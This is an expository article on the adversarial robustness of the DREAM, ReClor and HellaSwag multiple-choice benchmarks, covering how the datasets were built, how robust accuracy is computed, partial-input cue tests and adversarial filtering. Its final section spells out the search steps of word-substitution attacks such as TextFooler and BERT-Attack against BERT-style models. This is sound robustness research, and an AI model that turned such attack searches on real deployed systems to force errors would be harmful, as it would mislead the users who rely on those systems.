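# Adversarial Robustness of Multiple-Choice Reading and Commonsense Benchmarks: DREAM, ReClor and HellaSwag

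## The three datasets and the meaning of robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. With language, the alteration is usually a swapped word or an added sentence, and it usually must not change the answer a human reader would give. Researchers have measured this property on DREAM, ReClor and HellaSwag, three multiple-choice tests of English. Each question has one right option and two or three wrong ones, called distractors. DREAM has questions about short dialogues, ReClor has logic questions from admission exams, and HellaSwag has descriptions of everyday scenes that need a plausible next line.

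Researchers study adversarial robustness largely because they suspect that models rely on shallow cues, features that predict the right answer without the reasoning the question is meant to test. One example is a word that appears more often in right options than in wrong ones. A model that relies on such cues can do well on the original questions and fail when the wording changes, so researchers often take a large drop in accuracy under attack as a sign of this reliance. Whether that inference is sound depends on how the questions were built, how the model chooses an answer, and what the attacker may change.

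### Where the questions come from

For *DREAM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2019) collected 10,197 questions on 6,444 dialogues from English exams for Chinese learners aged 12 to 22. A typical dialogue has two speakers and about 86 words. When an exam question had more than three options, the team dropped wrong ones at random, so every question has three options and random guessing scores one third.

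In an invented example in the style of DREAM, a woman asks a man whether he is taking the 4:15 train, and he replies that he has just missed it and that the next one leaves an hour later. The question is when the man will probably leave, and the options are 4:15, 4:45 and 5:15. The distractor 4:15 appears word for word in the dialogue and the correct answer does not, which is common in DREAM. Only 16.3% of DREAM's correct answers appear word for word in the dialogue. In the development set, which researchers hold back to check models before the final test, 54.5% of questions have at least one distractor that matches the dialogue's wording more closely than the correct answer does. About 85% of DREAM's questions need information from more than one sentence.

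Two annotators answered a quarter of the test questions, with an average accuracy of 95.5%. They judged 98.6% of those questions to have a single clear answer, and Sun and colleagues treat that figure as the ceiling on accuracy.

ReClor is much harder for people. It contains 6,138 questions that Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) gathered from websites and books, 91% of them from past papers of the GMAT and LSAT, the admission tests for business and law schools. Each question has its own short passage. The exams offer five options, but the team removed one wrong option at random, leaving four, so random guessing would score 25% on average. An item in this style might read as follows.

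> A town put speed cameras on its main road in March. Over the next six months accidents on that road fell by a fifth. The council concludes that the cameras have made drivers more careful. Which one of the following, if true, most weakens the argument?
>
> (A) Some drivers have complained about the cameras.
> (B) The cameras cost less than police patrols.
> (C) A bypass opened in March and took a third of the traffic off the main road.
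> (D) The speed limit on the main road did not change.

The answer is C. All four options are sensible, on-topic sentences, but they differ in how they bear on the argument. The options are also long, averaging about 21 words compared with 5 in DREAM.

The human accuracy figure for ReClor is imprecise. Yu and colleagues drew 100 test questions at random, gave ten to each of ten graduate students, and got an average of 63.0%. With only 100 answers, the sampling error alone is nine or ten points either way. They assumed a ceiling of 100%, reasoning that the exams contain no ambiguous questions. They also divided the test set into an easy part, which models could answer from the options alone, and a hard part containing the rest.

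HellaSwag (some papers write HellaSWAG) differs from both in who wrote the wrong answers. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, took 25,000 contexts from ActivityNet, a collection of captions for videos of human activities, and 45,000 from the how-to site WikiHow. The right ending is the text that really came next. A language model wrote the distractors, and the team then ran a procedure called adversarial filtering, which keeps the machine-written endings that a classifier fails to tell from the human ones. There are four endings per item, so chance is again one quarter. For example:

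> A boy kneels on the lawn beside a bicycle and pulls the flat tyre off the rim. He
>
> (A) rides the tyre down to the rim while the bicycle claps.
> (B) holds the inner tube under water in a bucket and looks for bubbles.
> (C) puts on a helmet and begins to pump the lawn with both hands.
> (D) sits on the tube and shows the camera how to peel a rim.

People find HellaSwag easy, with a reported accuracy of 95.6%, but two features of the set-up raise that number. It is the accuracy of a majority vote of five crowd workers, whereas DREAM's figure is an average over individuals. Also, during construction, workers flagged machine-written endings that sounded realistic so that the team could replace them, and the team then kept the contexts with the highest agreement. The 95.6% is a fair description of the finished dataset, but not of how often one person alone would be right.

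Exam writers chose the wrong options in DREAM and ReClor to tempt human candidates. In HellaSwag, a filter selected them to be hard for BERT-Large, which belongs to the same family as the models researchers later attacked. A low clean score for such a model on HellaSwag is therefore partly a result of that selection.

### How a model picks an option

Most of the attack studies on these datasets use encoder models, which process the whole input at once. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018; RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later models with a similar design. Researchers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it, which means training it further on questions from the dataset.

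An encoder of this kind never receives the options side by side. For a question with four options, the software builds four inputs, each holding the same passage and question followed by one option. The model processes each input separately and turns it into a list of numbers, $C_i$ for option $i$. Fine-tuning adds one further list of numbers, $V$, and the score of an option is the dot product of the two (multiply the lists entry by entry and add up). The passage of the original BERT paper that Potts, in *Analysis methods in NLP*, reproduces in his Stanford course slides then converts the scores $s_i = V \cdot C_i$ into probabilities:

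$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Training raises the probability of the correct option. At test time, the model picks the option with the highest score. Converting scores to probabilities doesn't change their order, so only the raw scores matter. Zellers and colleagues scored every neural model in their comparison this way, with one number per ending, and Yu and colleagues did the same with slightly more elaborate final layers.

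The model answers correctly when the right option scores higher than the highest-scoring distractor. The difference between those two scores is the margin, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero. Because each option is scored in a separate input, rewording one distractor changes only that distractor's score. Rewording the shared passage changes all the scores, which helps the attacker only if they change by different amounts.

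Large language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, do not need a separate scoring layer for each dataset. Researchers apply them to multiple-choice questions in at least three ways, which differ enough to matter.

One way to choose an answer is to add up the log-probabilities the model gives each option's tokens after the question and take the option with the highest total. This rule penalizes long options, because every extra token adds a negative number. For example, an ending of five tokens with probability 0.3 each totals about −6.0, and one of twelve tokens with probability 0.5 each totals about −8.3. The rule picks the short ending, although the model gave every token of the long one a higher probability. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −1.20 and −0.69 and reverses the choice. Accuracy under this second rule is usually called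 normalized accuracy, and *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) reports it for HellaSwag. The choice of rule also matters on ReClor, because correct options in the training set average 23.06 tokens and wrong ones 21.82.

Another way is to list all the options with letters in a single prompt and take the letter the model returns. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses ReClor this way, with a single letter as the reference answer. The third way lets the model write freely. *GRAD-SUM* (2024), a study of automatic prompt improvement, lists the four HellaSwag endings in the prompt, asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, and accepts any output that a reasonable person would take to match the correct ending.

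With either kind of prompt, the model processes all the options together, so editing one distractor or reordering the options can shift the probability of every answer. An encoder scores each option separately, so an attack tuned against those scores targets a rather different function from the one that a lettered prompt uses. The drop in accuracy on one is therefore a poor predictor of the size of the drop on the other.

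### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate

Three percentages recur in this literature, though papers do not always report all of them. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered questions that a model answers correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all questions that it still answers correctly after the attacker has altered them within the rules. Attack success rate counts only the questions the model originally answered correctly, and is the share of those that it gets wrong after the attack.

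Suppose a test has $N$ questions, the model gets $K$ of them right, and the attack breaks $B$ of those $K$. Clean accuracy is $K/N$ and the attack success rate is $B/K$. The questions that survive number $K - B$, so

$$\text{robust} = \frac{K-B}{N} = \frac{K}{N}\left(1-\frac{B}{K}\right) = \text{clean} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

*Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports all three numbers for BERT-base on the DREAM development set, under an attack that switches off a small part of the model's internal processing. Clean accuracy is 64.7%, the attack success rate is 98.9% and robust accuracy is 0.7%, which matches the formula (64.7 × 0.011 = 0.71). The model answers about 1,320 of the 2,040 questions correctly without the attack and about 14 with it.

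The other DREAM, ReClor and HellaSwag rows in the same table also pass the check. The rows for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model labels as positive or negative, do not quite pass. Clean accuracy of 93.9% and an attack success rate of 27.4% should give a robust accuracy of 68.2%, but the table has 67.8%. The gap is too large to come from rounding and too small to change any conclusion, but the identity is an easy way to catch such discrepancies.

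It also shows why attack success rate alone is a poor basis for ranking models. A model with 40% clean accuracy that loses half its right answers ends at 20%, while a model with 90% clean accuracy that loses 70% of them ends at 27%. Attacks succeed more often against the second model, but it has the higher robust accuracy. Which one is more robust depends on whether one cares about how many answers stay correct or what proportion of correct answers is lost. The drop in percentage points, by contrast, is limited by clean accuracy. BERT-base scores 39.6% on HellaSwag in the same study, so it cannot lose more than 39.6 points there, however fragile it is.

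Robust accuracy can fall below chance. Random guessing would score 33% on DREAM, far above the robust accuracy of 0.7%. The attacker tries many alterations of each question and needs only one to cause an error, so a score below chance does not mean that the model has learned to prefer wrong answers.

The identity rests on a convention, namely that questions the model already got wrong stay wrong. Attack studies satisfy it by leaving those questions alone. When researchers instead alter every question once and give the whole altered set to a model, some of the alterations will repair errors by accident, and accuracy on the altered set becomes

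$$\text{clean} \times (1 - \text{share broken}) + (1 - \text{clean}) \times \text{share repaired}.$$

If a model has 65% clean accuracy, and altering the questions breaks a fifth of its right answers and corrects a tenth of its wrong ones, it scores 55.5% on the altered set. The share of questions it answers correctly both before and after the alteration is 52%. Papers sometimes call both kinds of figure "robust accuracy".

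### What the attacker may change

These percentages can't be interpreted without the perturbation budget, the limit on what an attacker may alter. For text, the natural limit is a number of words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) allows the attacker to replace at most $R$ words in a text $X$ of $L$ words, each with a synonym from a fixed list for that word. Setting $R$ to a fraction of $L$ limits the share of words replaced. Even small lists allow many versions of a text. With five permitted forms of each word, a ten-word text has nearly ten million versions if every word may be replaced.

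Limiting how many words change does not ensure that the meaning stays the same, so most word attacks add a similarity threshold. Ye and colleagues allow a synonym only if its vector (a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together) has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Ordinary word vectors place opposites such as "hot" and "cold" near each other because they occur in similar sentences, so Ye and colleagues adjust the vectors to push them apart. Other studies measure the similarity of whole sentences. These thresholds all approximate the requirement that a change be label-preserving, meaning that the right answer stays right for a human reader. The approximation is least reliable for ReClor, because replacing "most" with "many" is a small change in vector terms but can invalidate an argument.

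Other budgets limit changes to embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder first converts tokens into. An attacker with access to the model can change these numbers directly, without changing any words. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) allow any change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_F \le 0.1$, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Most points in this ball around the original input correspond to no words, so people can't read the altered input and directly check whether the label is still correct. This is less of a problem for Wu and colleagues, who use the ball for training.

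The attack by Liong and colleagues works further inside the model. For every pair of tokens, an encoder repeatedly computes a weight for how much the first should draw on the second, and stores these weights in square tables with one row and one column per token. The attack blocks a share of the cells, 1% in the main experiments. For a text of 15 tokens, that is 2 of 225 cells.

There is no standard way to convert between a number of synonym swaps, an embedding perturbation of 0.1 and 1% of attention cells, and robustness to one does not imply robustness to another. Even the same kind of budget has different effects at different text lengths. If an attack can block 1% of attention cells, the number of blocked cells grows with the square of the length, reaching about 164 for a 128-token text. If the total norm of the embedding perturbation is fixed, longer texts allow less change per token.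 Spread evenly, a norm of 0.1 allows 0.025 per token over 16 tokens, but only about 0.009 over 128. Comparing DREAM with ReClor at "the same budget" is therefore partly a comparison of text lengths.

Robust accuracy also depends on the query limit, which is how many altered versions of each question the attacker may try on the model. Liong and colleagues ran their attack on DREAM with limits of 144 and 36 tries per question. With the model and the 1% share unchanged, robust accuracy was 0.7% at the higher limit and 5.7% at the lower one. Someone who saw only these two results might conclude that they came from different models, one several times more robust than the other.

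Robust accuracy against a particular attack is an upper limit on what the model would keep against the best attack within the same budget, because a better search might succeed where that attack failed. Ye and colleagues instead calculated a lower limit. On film reviews from the IMDB site, plain BERT scored 91% clean and 20.1% under a word-substitution attack. They then built a smoothed version, which takes the most common answer over many randomly reworded copies of a review, and obtained a certified accuracy of 87.35%. This is the share of reviews for which a statistical test establishes, at a chosen confidence level, that no permitted rewording changes the correct answer. The 20.1% and the 87.35% are not directly comparable, because they belong to different models and the first is an upper limit while the second is a lower limit.

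### Where clean scores stand

Most of these experiments use BERT-base, whose clean scores are modest. The table compares them with chance and human accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Chance | People | BERT-base in the dataset's own paper | BERT-base in Wu and colleagues | BERT-base in Liong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 33.3 | 95.5 | – | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| ReClor | 25.0 | 63.0 | 47.3 | – | 51.8 |
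| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 95.6 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 39.6 |

The disagreements on ReClor come partly from the split. Yu and colleagues got 47.3% on the test set but 54.6% on the validation set, and Liong and colleagues report results on the validation set, which they call the development set. Input length probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Yu and colleagues allowed 256 tokens per input, whereas the longest ReClor input in Liong and colleagues' experiments had 128 tokens and the average had 125.1. This suggests that a 128-token limit cut off part of many questions, so the model they attacked may have received incomplete text.

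Stronger encoders soon did much better. On ReClor, RoBERTa-large reached 65.1% in 2020 after extra training on RACE, a larger set of school reading exams, slightly above the ten graduate students. The rise on HellaSwag was steeper. In 2019, BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best result in the comparison by Zellers and colleagues, who extrapolated that human-level accuracy would take about 100,000 years of computing on one GPU unless algorithms improved. On 5 May 2022, a DeBERTa model trained by Wu and colleagues reached 94.9%, within a point of the human figure.

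These scores are historical, and they show how quickly clean accuracy on these tests can become outdated. The 94.9% a fine-tuned encoder scored in 2022 is not an estimate of what a large language model scores in 2026. ReClor, at least, is still used to evaluate large language models, as in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* But these models are scored on lettered prompts or written answers, so even a current figure would not be directly comparable with the BERT-base columns above.

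## What models score when part of the question is removed

Researchers use partial-input tests to find out which parts of an item a model's score depends on, because the clean score does not show this. They remove the passage, the question or both and measure accuracy again. If a model scores well above chance from the options alone, the options must contain clues to the right answer.

For instance, option C in the speed-camera question above says that a bypass opened and took a third of the traffic. It is the only option that describes an event and gives its size, which is clear even without the passage. If the right answers to "weaken the argument" questions often look like this, a model can learn to prefer such options without seeing the argument.

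A score above chance with part of the question removed shows that the remaining text contains a usable cue, but not that a model given the whole question relies on it. Suppose a model scores 43% from the options alone and 56% with the full input. It may get 43 of those points from the cue and the other 13 from the passage. Or it may get all 56 from the passage, with many of those questions also happening to have options that give away the answer. Both explanations fit the two scores, so telling them apart requires altering the full input and checking whether the model's answers change.

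A score at chance shows only that one model, trained on one set of questions, found no cue. Cues can come from world knowledge as well as from accidents of wording. For example, an option in which a man gets his hair cut at a petrol station is probably wrong whatever the dialogue was. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which a candidate can work out the answer from world knowledge alone.

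Scores on three-option and four-option questions also need a common scale. One crude but useful correction treats the model as certain on a share $s$ of the questions and as guessing on the rest. With accuracy $a$ and chance level $c$,

$$s = \frac{a-c}{1-c}.$$

An accuracy of 50% gives $s = 25\%$ on DREAM and $s = 33\%$ on ReClor or HellaSwag.

### Reading comprehension without the reading

Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran this test on five popular reading datasets in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, after other researchers had found similar problems in visual question answering and sentence inference tests. They paired passages with random questions or replaced the passage with random text, and left the rest of each model's setup unchanged.

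Models given only the passage scored above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short synthetic stories. Scores were much lower on SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text inside the passage. A model that scored 79.1 with the full input (on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) scored 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question.

Kaushik and Lipton's results also show that the drop in score from removing the passage depends on the model as much as on the dataset. On a task that asks for a name missing from a sentence in a children's book, an older memory network scored 35.0% with the passage and 29.1% without it. The Gated Attention Reader, a stronger model, fell from 74.9% to 50.6%. A model that makes poor use of passages will make any dataset look as though the passage hardly matters. Kaushik and Lipton recommended that papers on new datasets or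 new models report scores with the question removed and with the passage removed.

### DREAM: removing and scrambling the dialogue

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to DREAM and four other multiple-choice datasets: RACE (school exams), MCTest (children's stories), and MCScript and MCScript2.0 (everyday activities). They fine-tuned BERT-large on training examples with the passage, the question or both removed, or with the word order of those parts scrambled. The table gives accuracy in percent for DREAM, the high-school part of RACE, and MCScript, which has only two options per question.

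| Change to the training questions | DREAM | RACE (high school) | MCScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 64.7 | 87.7 |
| Question removed | 62.2 | 57.8 | 84.5 |
| Question scrambled | 50.5 | 62.5 | 86.7 |
| Passage scrambled | 46.8 | 56.6 | 86.5 |
| Passage removed | 41.9 | 51.5 | 76.8 |
| Both scrambled | 41.2 | 55.0 | 83.3 |
| Both removed | 41.5 | 45.3 | 72.5 |
| Chance | 33.3 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

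Si and colleagues changed only the training questions and left the test questions whole. The 41.5% on DREAM therefore comes from a model that was fine-tuned without dialogues but received them at test time. It is not quite an option-only score, and the mismatch between training and test could have raised or lowered it.

At face value, DREAM's options reveal less about the correct answer than those of high-school RACE or MCScript. After correction for guessing, the model trained on options alone scores 12% on DREAM, 27% on high-school RACE and 45% on MCScript. Option length doesn't help on DREAM either, since always picking the longest option scores 34.3%.

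Removing DREAM's questions from training barely lowers the score, from 62.8% to 62.2%. A model may not need the question when the options reveal its subject. If they are 4:15, 4:45 and 5:15, for example, the question is obviously about a time, and the dialogue may leave only one sensible answer. But scrambling the questions lowers the score by 12 points, although a scrambled question contains more information than a missing one. The model probably learned something unhelpful from the scrambled questions and then applied it to normal ones. Si and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so the drop could also come from an unlucky training run.

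Researchers concluded that BERT does not need correct word order to solve these datasets. That seems fair for MCScript, where scrambling the passages lowers BERT's score by 1.2 points. But on DREAM, scrambling the dialogues removes 16 of the 29.5 points that BERT scores above chance.

A second experiment in the same paper also casts doubt on the conclusion for DREAM, and it reveals more about what a normally trained model relies on. Si and colleagues trained BERT on intact questions, then altered the distractors at test time and left the right answer alone. Appending a random sentence from the dialogue to each distractor lowered accuracy on DREAM from 62.8% to 35.2%. When they also scrambled the words of the resulting distractors, accuracy was 59.3%. Appending the correct answer to each distractor gave 47.9%, and scrambling the result gave 76.1%, well above the clean score. The readable and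 scrambled versions contain the same kinds of words, and in the second pair exactly the same words, so the gaps of 24 and 28 points must come mostly from word order.

BERT's sensitivity to word order did not always keep it from choosing scrambled text. Replacing each distractor with a scrambled sentence from the dialogue lowered its accuracy to 30.6%, slightly below chance. BERT often scored these scrambled sentences above a readable correct answer. It appears to rely on word overlap between option and dialogue, which an option-only test cannot detect because it removes the dialogue.

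### ReClor: the easy part and the hard part

Yu and colleagues used option-only models to sort ReClor's 1,000 test questions. They fine-tuned GPT, GPT-2, BERT-base, XLNet-base and RoBERTa-base on the answer options alone, four times each with different random seeds. The models' average test accuracies ranged from 41.7% to 43.2%, against a chance level of 25%.

For each model, the ReClor paper kept the questions that all four runs answered correctly, which came to between 200 and 245. It then merged the five lists, because different models may find different cues. The merged list of 440 questions is the easy part of the test set, and the remaining 560 questions are the hard part.

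Individual words cannot account for much of that 43%. Among tokens that occur at least 20 times in the training options, "motive" is the most closely tied to right answers, with 65% of its occurrences in right options, but it occurs only 23 times. The ten most predictive tokens together occur 235 times among more than 18,000 training options, so the models must have used something more diffuse than a list of words.

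The table shows how models that received the passage, question and options did on each part, with and without earlier training on RACE.

| | Easy part | Hard part | Easy part, after RACE | Hard part, after RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 73.0 | 23.8 | – | – |
| GPT-2 | 73.0 | 27.0 | – | – |
| BERT-base | 71.6 | 28.2 | 68.9 | 34.3 |
| BERT-large | 72.0 | 32.3 | 73.9 | 39.3 |
| XLNet-base | 75.2 | 30.9 | 76.1 | 39.3 |
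| XLNet-large | 75.7 | 40.5 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 71.1 | 30.7 | 72.5 | 37.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 75.5 | 40.0 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
| Graduate students | 57.1 | 67.2 | – | – |

Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models exploit cues in the options and do little logical reasoning. One would expect this pattern if they were right, but two features of the split exaggerate it.

Requiring four correct runs removes fewer lucky answers than it appears to. Yu and colleagues calculate that a guesser would meet this requirement on 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, of questions. That assumes the runs guess independently, but they share the same pretrained weights and training questions, so they will tend to make the same choices, including on questions whose options contain no real cue. If the runs always agreed, the requirement would remove no lucky answers.

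The hard part has the opposite bias. It contains only questions that option-only models failed at least sometimes, so option-only accuracy on it is unusually low, at 21.3% for BERT-large and 22.5% for RoBERTa-large. Those are the right baselines for the hard column, rather than 25%. Against them, the passage and question add 11 points for BERT-large and 17.5 for RoBERTa-large, compared with only 2.7 and 6.0 on the easy part. So even the 2019 models made some use of the passage, mostly on questions where the options did not already give the answer away.

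The graduate students' scores offer a weak check on whether the easy questions are simply easier to reason about. Their scores match 24 correct answers out of 42 easy questions and 39 out of 58 hard ones, for a total of 63 out of 100. They did ten points worse on the easy questions, but the sampling error on that difference is also about ten points. The data show no sign that people find the easy questions easier, though the samples are too small to reveal a modest difference.

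### HellaSwag: filtering out the cues in advance

The ReClor paper measured the cues in the finished dataset, while HellaSwag was built using a method meant to remove them. Rowan Zellers and three colleagues had introduced that method a year earlier in *SWAG* (2018), a set of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video.

SWAG's distractors came from a fairly simple language model. The filter combined four small classifiers that used low-level features such as sentence length, average word content and how predictable the text was to a language model. During filtering, their combined accuracy fell from 60% to near chance. The best model in the original paper reached 59.2% on SWAG. BERT-large then scored 86.3%, against 88% for people, according to results that Potts reproduces.

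To find out why, Zellers and colleagues tested BERT-large on SWAG's validation questions with parts of the input removed or scrambled. It scored 86.7% with the full input and 74.8% with only the endings. Scrambling the words inside each ending while keeping the context lowered accuracy by less than 10 points. With no context and scrambled endings, BERT still scored 60.4%. The four weaker classifiers had scored close to chance on the same dataset.

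For HellaSwag the team kept the procedure and replaced both the writer and the filter with stronger models. It works as follows.

1. The team fine-tunes GPT on video captions or WikiHow articles and samples many possible endings for each context.
2. Each context gets a starting set of machine-written endings, nine for a video caption and five for a WikiHow article, next to the real one.
3. The team splits the questions at random, 80% to 20%, and trains a fresh copy of BERT-Large on the larger part to pick the real ending out of four.
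4. That copy answers the questions in the smaller part. Wherever it easily recognizes a machine-written ending, the team swaps in another from the pool.
5. The team draws a new random split and repeats the cycle until BERT-Large's accuracy stops falling.

The model that generated the endings mattered as much as the filter. When Zellers and colleagues used BERT-Large to filter endings from SWAG's old language model, accuracy never fell below about 75%, because the pool contained too few endings that could pass for human. With GPT's endings it fell below 30%. On WikiHow, accuracy stopped falling at about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two and 50% for three, since a longer text gives the generator more chances to make a detectable mistake. Zellers and colleagues chose two-sentence endings.

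Filtering alone made some questions unfair to people. On the filtered video captions, BERT scored 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. Replacing the endings that workers flagged as realistic raised human accuracy to 94%, but it also made the captions easier for BERT-Large, which scored 51.7% on them in the final test set.

### What the filter guarantees about later models

Filtering endings until a model's accuracy is low shows only that this kind of model, with that much training data, cannot reliably separate the real endings from the fake ones selected by the filter. The difficulty does seem to carry over to weaker models. A pre-BERT system that scored 59% on SWAG got 33.3% on HellaSwag, although it was not used in the filtering.

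The difficulty created by adversarial filtering carries over much less well to models stronger than the filter. Zellers and colleagues tested this by filtering WikiHow endings with BERT-Base and then evaluating BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters. BERT-Large scored 63%. When the filter was SWAG's four small classifiers, BERT-Large's accuracy hardly dropped. Zellers and colleagues correctly took the 63% as a sign that a somewhat stronger model would not be enough to solve the dataset, but three years later a DeBERTa model scored within a point of humans.

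The filter also can't distinguish a shallow cue from common sense. BERT-Large had the context as well as the endings, so the filter would remove endings that BERT rejected for a stylistic tic along with those it rejected because the event made no sense. A later model may score high because it has better knowledge of everyday events or because it found cues that BERT missed, a possibility that Zellers and colleagues raised.

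### Language models without the HellaSwag question

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, ran the partial-input test on newer models with HellaSwag's 10,042 validation questions. In one version they deleted the context and the activity label, keeping only the opening words that some endings share. In another they replaced the question with the filler text "Lorem ipsum dolor...". They did not train models on the partial inputs, so the experiment measures how existing models respond without the question.

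The test covered ten models, eight small (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) and two large (32 billion). Each model chose the ending with the highest average log-probability per token. The two large models were also given the four endings as a numbered list in a prompt and answered with a digit. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same when the question was removed. For about 18% of the items, all ten models chose the correct ending without the question.

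The table gives some of the results with the filler text, in percent. The accuracies are sums of the shares that Chizhov and colleagues report.

| Model and method | Accuracy, full question | Accuracy, filler | Same answer both times | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, log-probability | 45 | 36 | 55 | 30 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, log-probability | 63 | 49 | 67 | 25 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B, log-probability | 84 | 63 | 71 | 10 |
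| OLMo-2 32B, log-probability | 87 | 67 | 73 | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B, digit | 92 | 70 | 70 | 3 |
| OLMo-2 32B, digit | 86 | 54 | 54 | 5 |

Every filler score is far above 25%, so HellaSwag's endings do contain usable cues, in spite of the filtering. Chizhov and colleagues go further and infer from the unchanged answers that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That doesn't follow, because two runs that are both often right will often agree even if they have nothing else in common. If a model is right with probability $p$ on the full question and $q$ on the filler version, and the two are unrelated, the expected agreement is roughly

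$$pq + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{3},$$

where the last term covers landing on the same wrong ending out of three. For Qwen answering with a digit this comes to 65%, against the 70% observed. For Llama-3.2 1B it comes to 37%, against 67%.

The small models seem to rank the endings mostly by how natural they sound, and the context seldom changes the ranking. Llama gave the same wrong answer with and without the context on a quarter of all questions, four times the rate expected by chance. For the large models answering with a digit, the agreement is close to chance, and adding the question raises accuracy by 22 points for Qwen and 32 for OLMo.

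Memorization is another possible explanation, since HellaSwag may have been in these models' training data. Chizhov and colleagues argue that it can't be the main one, because models also repeat their wrong answers and agreement was no higher for questions closely related to ones in the HellaSwag training set. They concede that they cannot rule out memorization for models whose training data is not public.

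### Faulty questions

Part of the cue in HellaSwag comes from grammatical errors. Chizhov and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the whole validation set, telling it which ending was labelled right. Claude marked the context as ungrammatical in 39.7% of questions, and in 95.7% of those from video captions. It found grammatical errors in 6.1% of right endings, and in at least one of the three wrong endings in 39.4% of questions. If wrong endings had errors only as often as right ones, about 17% of questions would have an error in at least one wrong ending. A model that prefers grammatical English therefore has an advantage.

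Claude also judged that the labelled answer was wrong in 3.7% of questions, that every ending was nonsense in 4.1%, and that another ending was just as good as the labelled one in 21.1%. An earlier blog post by Edwin Chen estimated from a sample of 300 that 36% of questions were faulty. When answering with a digit, the two 32-billion-parameter models still picked the labelled ending in 75% and 83% of the questions where Claude found no good ending.

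The 21.1% is probably too high. If a fifth of the questions really had two equally good endings, human majorities would choose the labelled ending on about half of those questions, and human accuracy could not be much above 89%. Zellers and colleagues measured 95.6%. Presumably people can often see a small difference between endings that Claude judged equally good.

In 2026 Chizhov and colleagues revised the paper under a new title, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, and added BenCheck, a software package that runs these checks on other datasets. With Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, accuracy on HellaSwag was 79.2% with the question, 64.6% with the question deleted and 52.3% with the filler text. The 12-point difference between deletion and filler shows that "accuracy without the question" depends on what replaces the question.

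BenCheck also makes HellaSwag look less exceptional. On PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, Gemma scored 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without. Corrected for guessing, those scores are 73% and 54%, close to HellaSwag's 72% and 53%. In 2025 Chizhov and colleagues advised against using HellaSwag at all in its current state. In the revision, they still call it a weak proxy for common sense but allow that its scores, alongside other benchmarks, may help to rank models.

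## Word substitutions searched against a model

Unlike partial-input tests, which remove parts of a question, word-substitution attacks keep the whole question and change its wording. They try many versions of the question on the model, use its scores to choose each change, and stop at the first version it gets wrong. Random changes would be a weak test because most words in a passage have little influence on the answer.

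### How the search works

Two widely used attacks of this kind are TextFooler (Jin et al., 2020) and BERT-Attack (Li et al., 2020). They follow much the same steps, and both need the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

1. The attack deletes or blanks out each word in turn and records how far the probability of the right answer falls. The words with the largest falls go to the top of a list.
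2. For the word at the top, it collects possible replacements.
3. It discards replacements that fail a similarity threshold or exceed a cap on the share of words changed.
4. It tries the remaining versions on the model. If one of them causes an error, the attack has succeeded and stops.
5. Otherwise it keeps the version that lowers the probability of the right answer most and moves on to the next word. It fails when it runs out of words or reaches its limit.

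Suppose that, in the DREAM-style dialogue where a man has just missed the 4:15 train and the next one leaves an hour later, a model gives the right answer, 5:15, a probability of 0.62. Deleting "missed" lowers the probability to 0.48, while deleting "train" lowers it only to 0.60, so the attack starts with "missed". It might first try "skipped", which leaves 5:15 at 0.55. If "overlooked" then lowers 5:15 to 0.41 and raises 4:15 to 0.45, the model answers 4:15 and the attack has succeeded by changing one word. A person would find "he has just overlooked it" odd, but would probably still answer 5:15.

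The two attacks differ mainly in where the replacements come from. *Adversarial GLUE*, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, describes TextFooler as using synonyms whose word vectors are close to the original word's, and BERT-Attack as using words that a pretrained BERT predicts for that position. BERT-Attack's replacements therefore tend to read more smoothly, but a word that fits the sentence may not mean the same thing. For example, replacing "missed" with "caught" in "he has just missed it" still gives a natural sentence, but it changes the answer to 4:15.

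### What the attacker may edit

Jin et al. and Li et al. designed their attacks for tasks with one or two texts and a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. A multiple-choice item has a passage, a question and several options, so anyone running the attack must decide which of these parts it may edit.

An attacker allowed to edit the answer options can lower the correct option's score or raise a distractor's, while an edit to the shared passage or question changes every option's score at once. Attacks that can edit the options should therefore succeed more often.

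The datasets differ in how many words an attack can replace in the answer options. DREAM's options average five words, and some, such as "5:15", have no synonym, so most of the replaceable words are in the dialogue. ReClor's four options together have over 80 words. HellaSwag's wrong endings contain grammatical errors more often than its right ones, so a clumsy synonym can make the right ending resemble a distractor.

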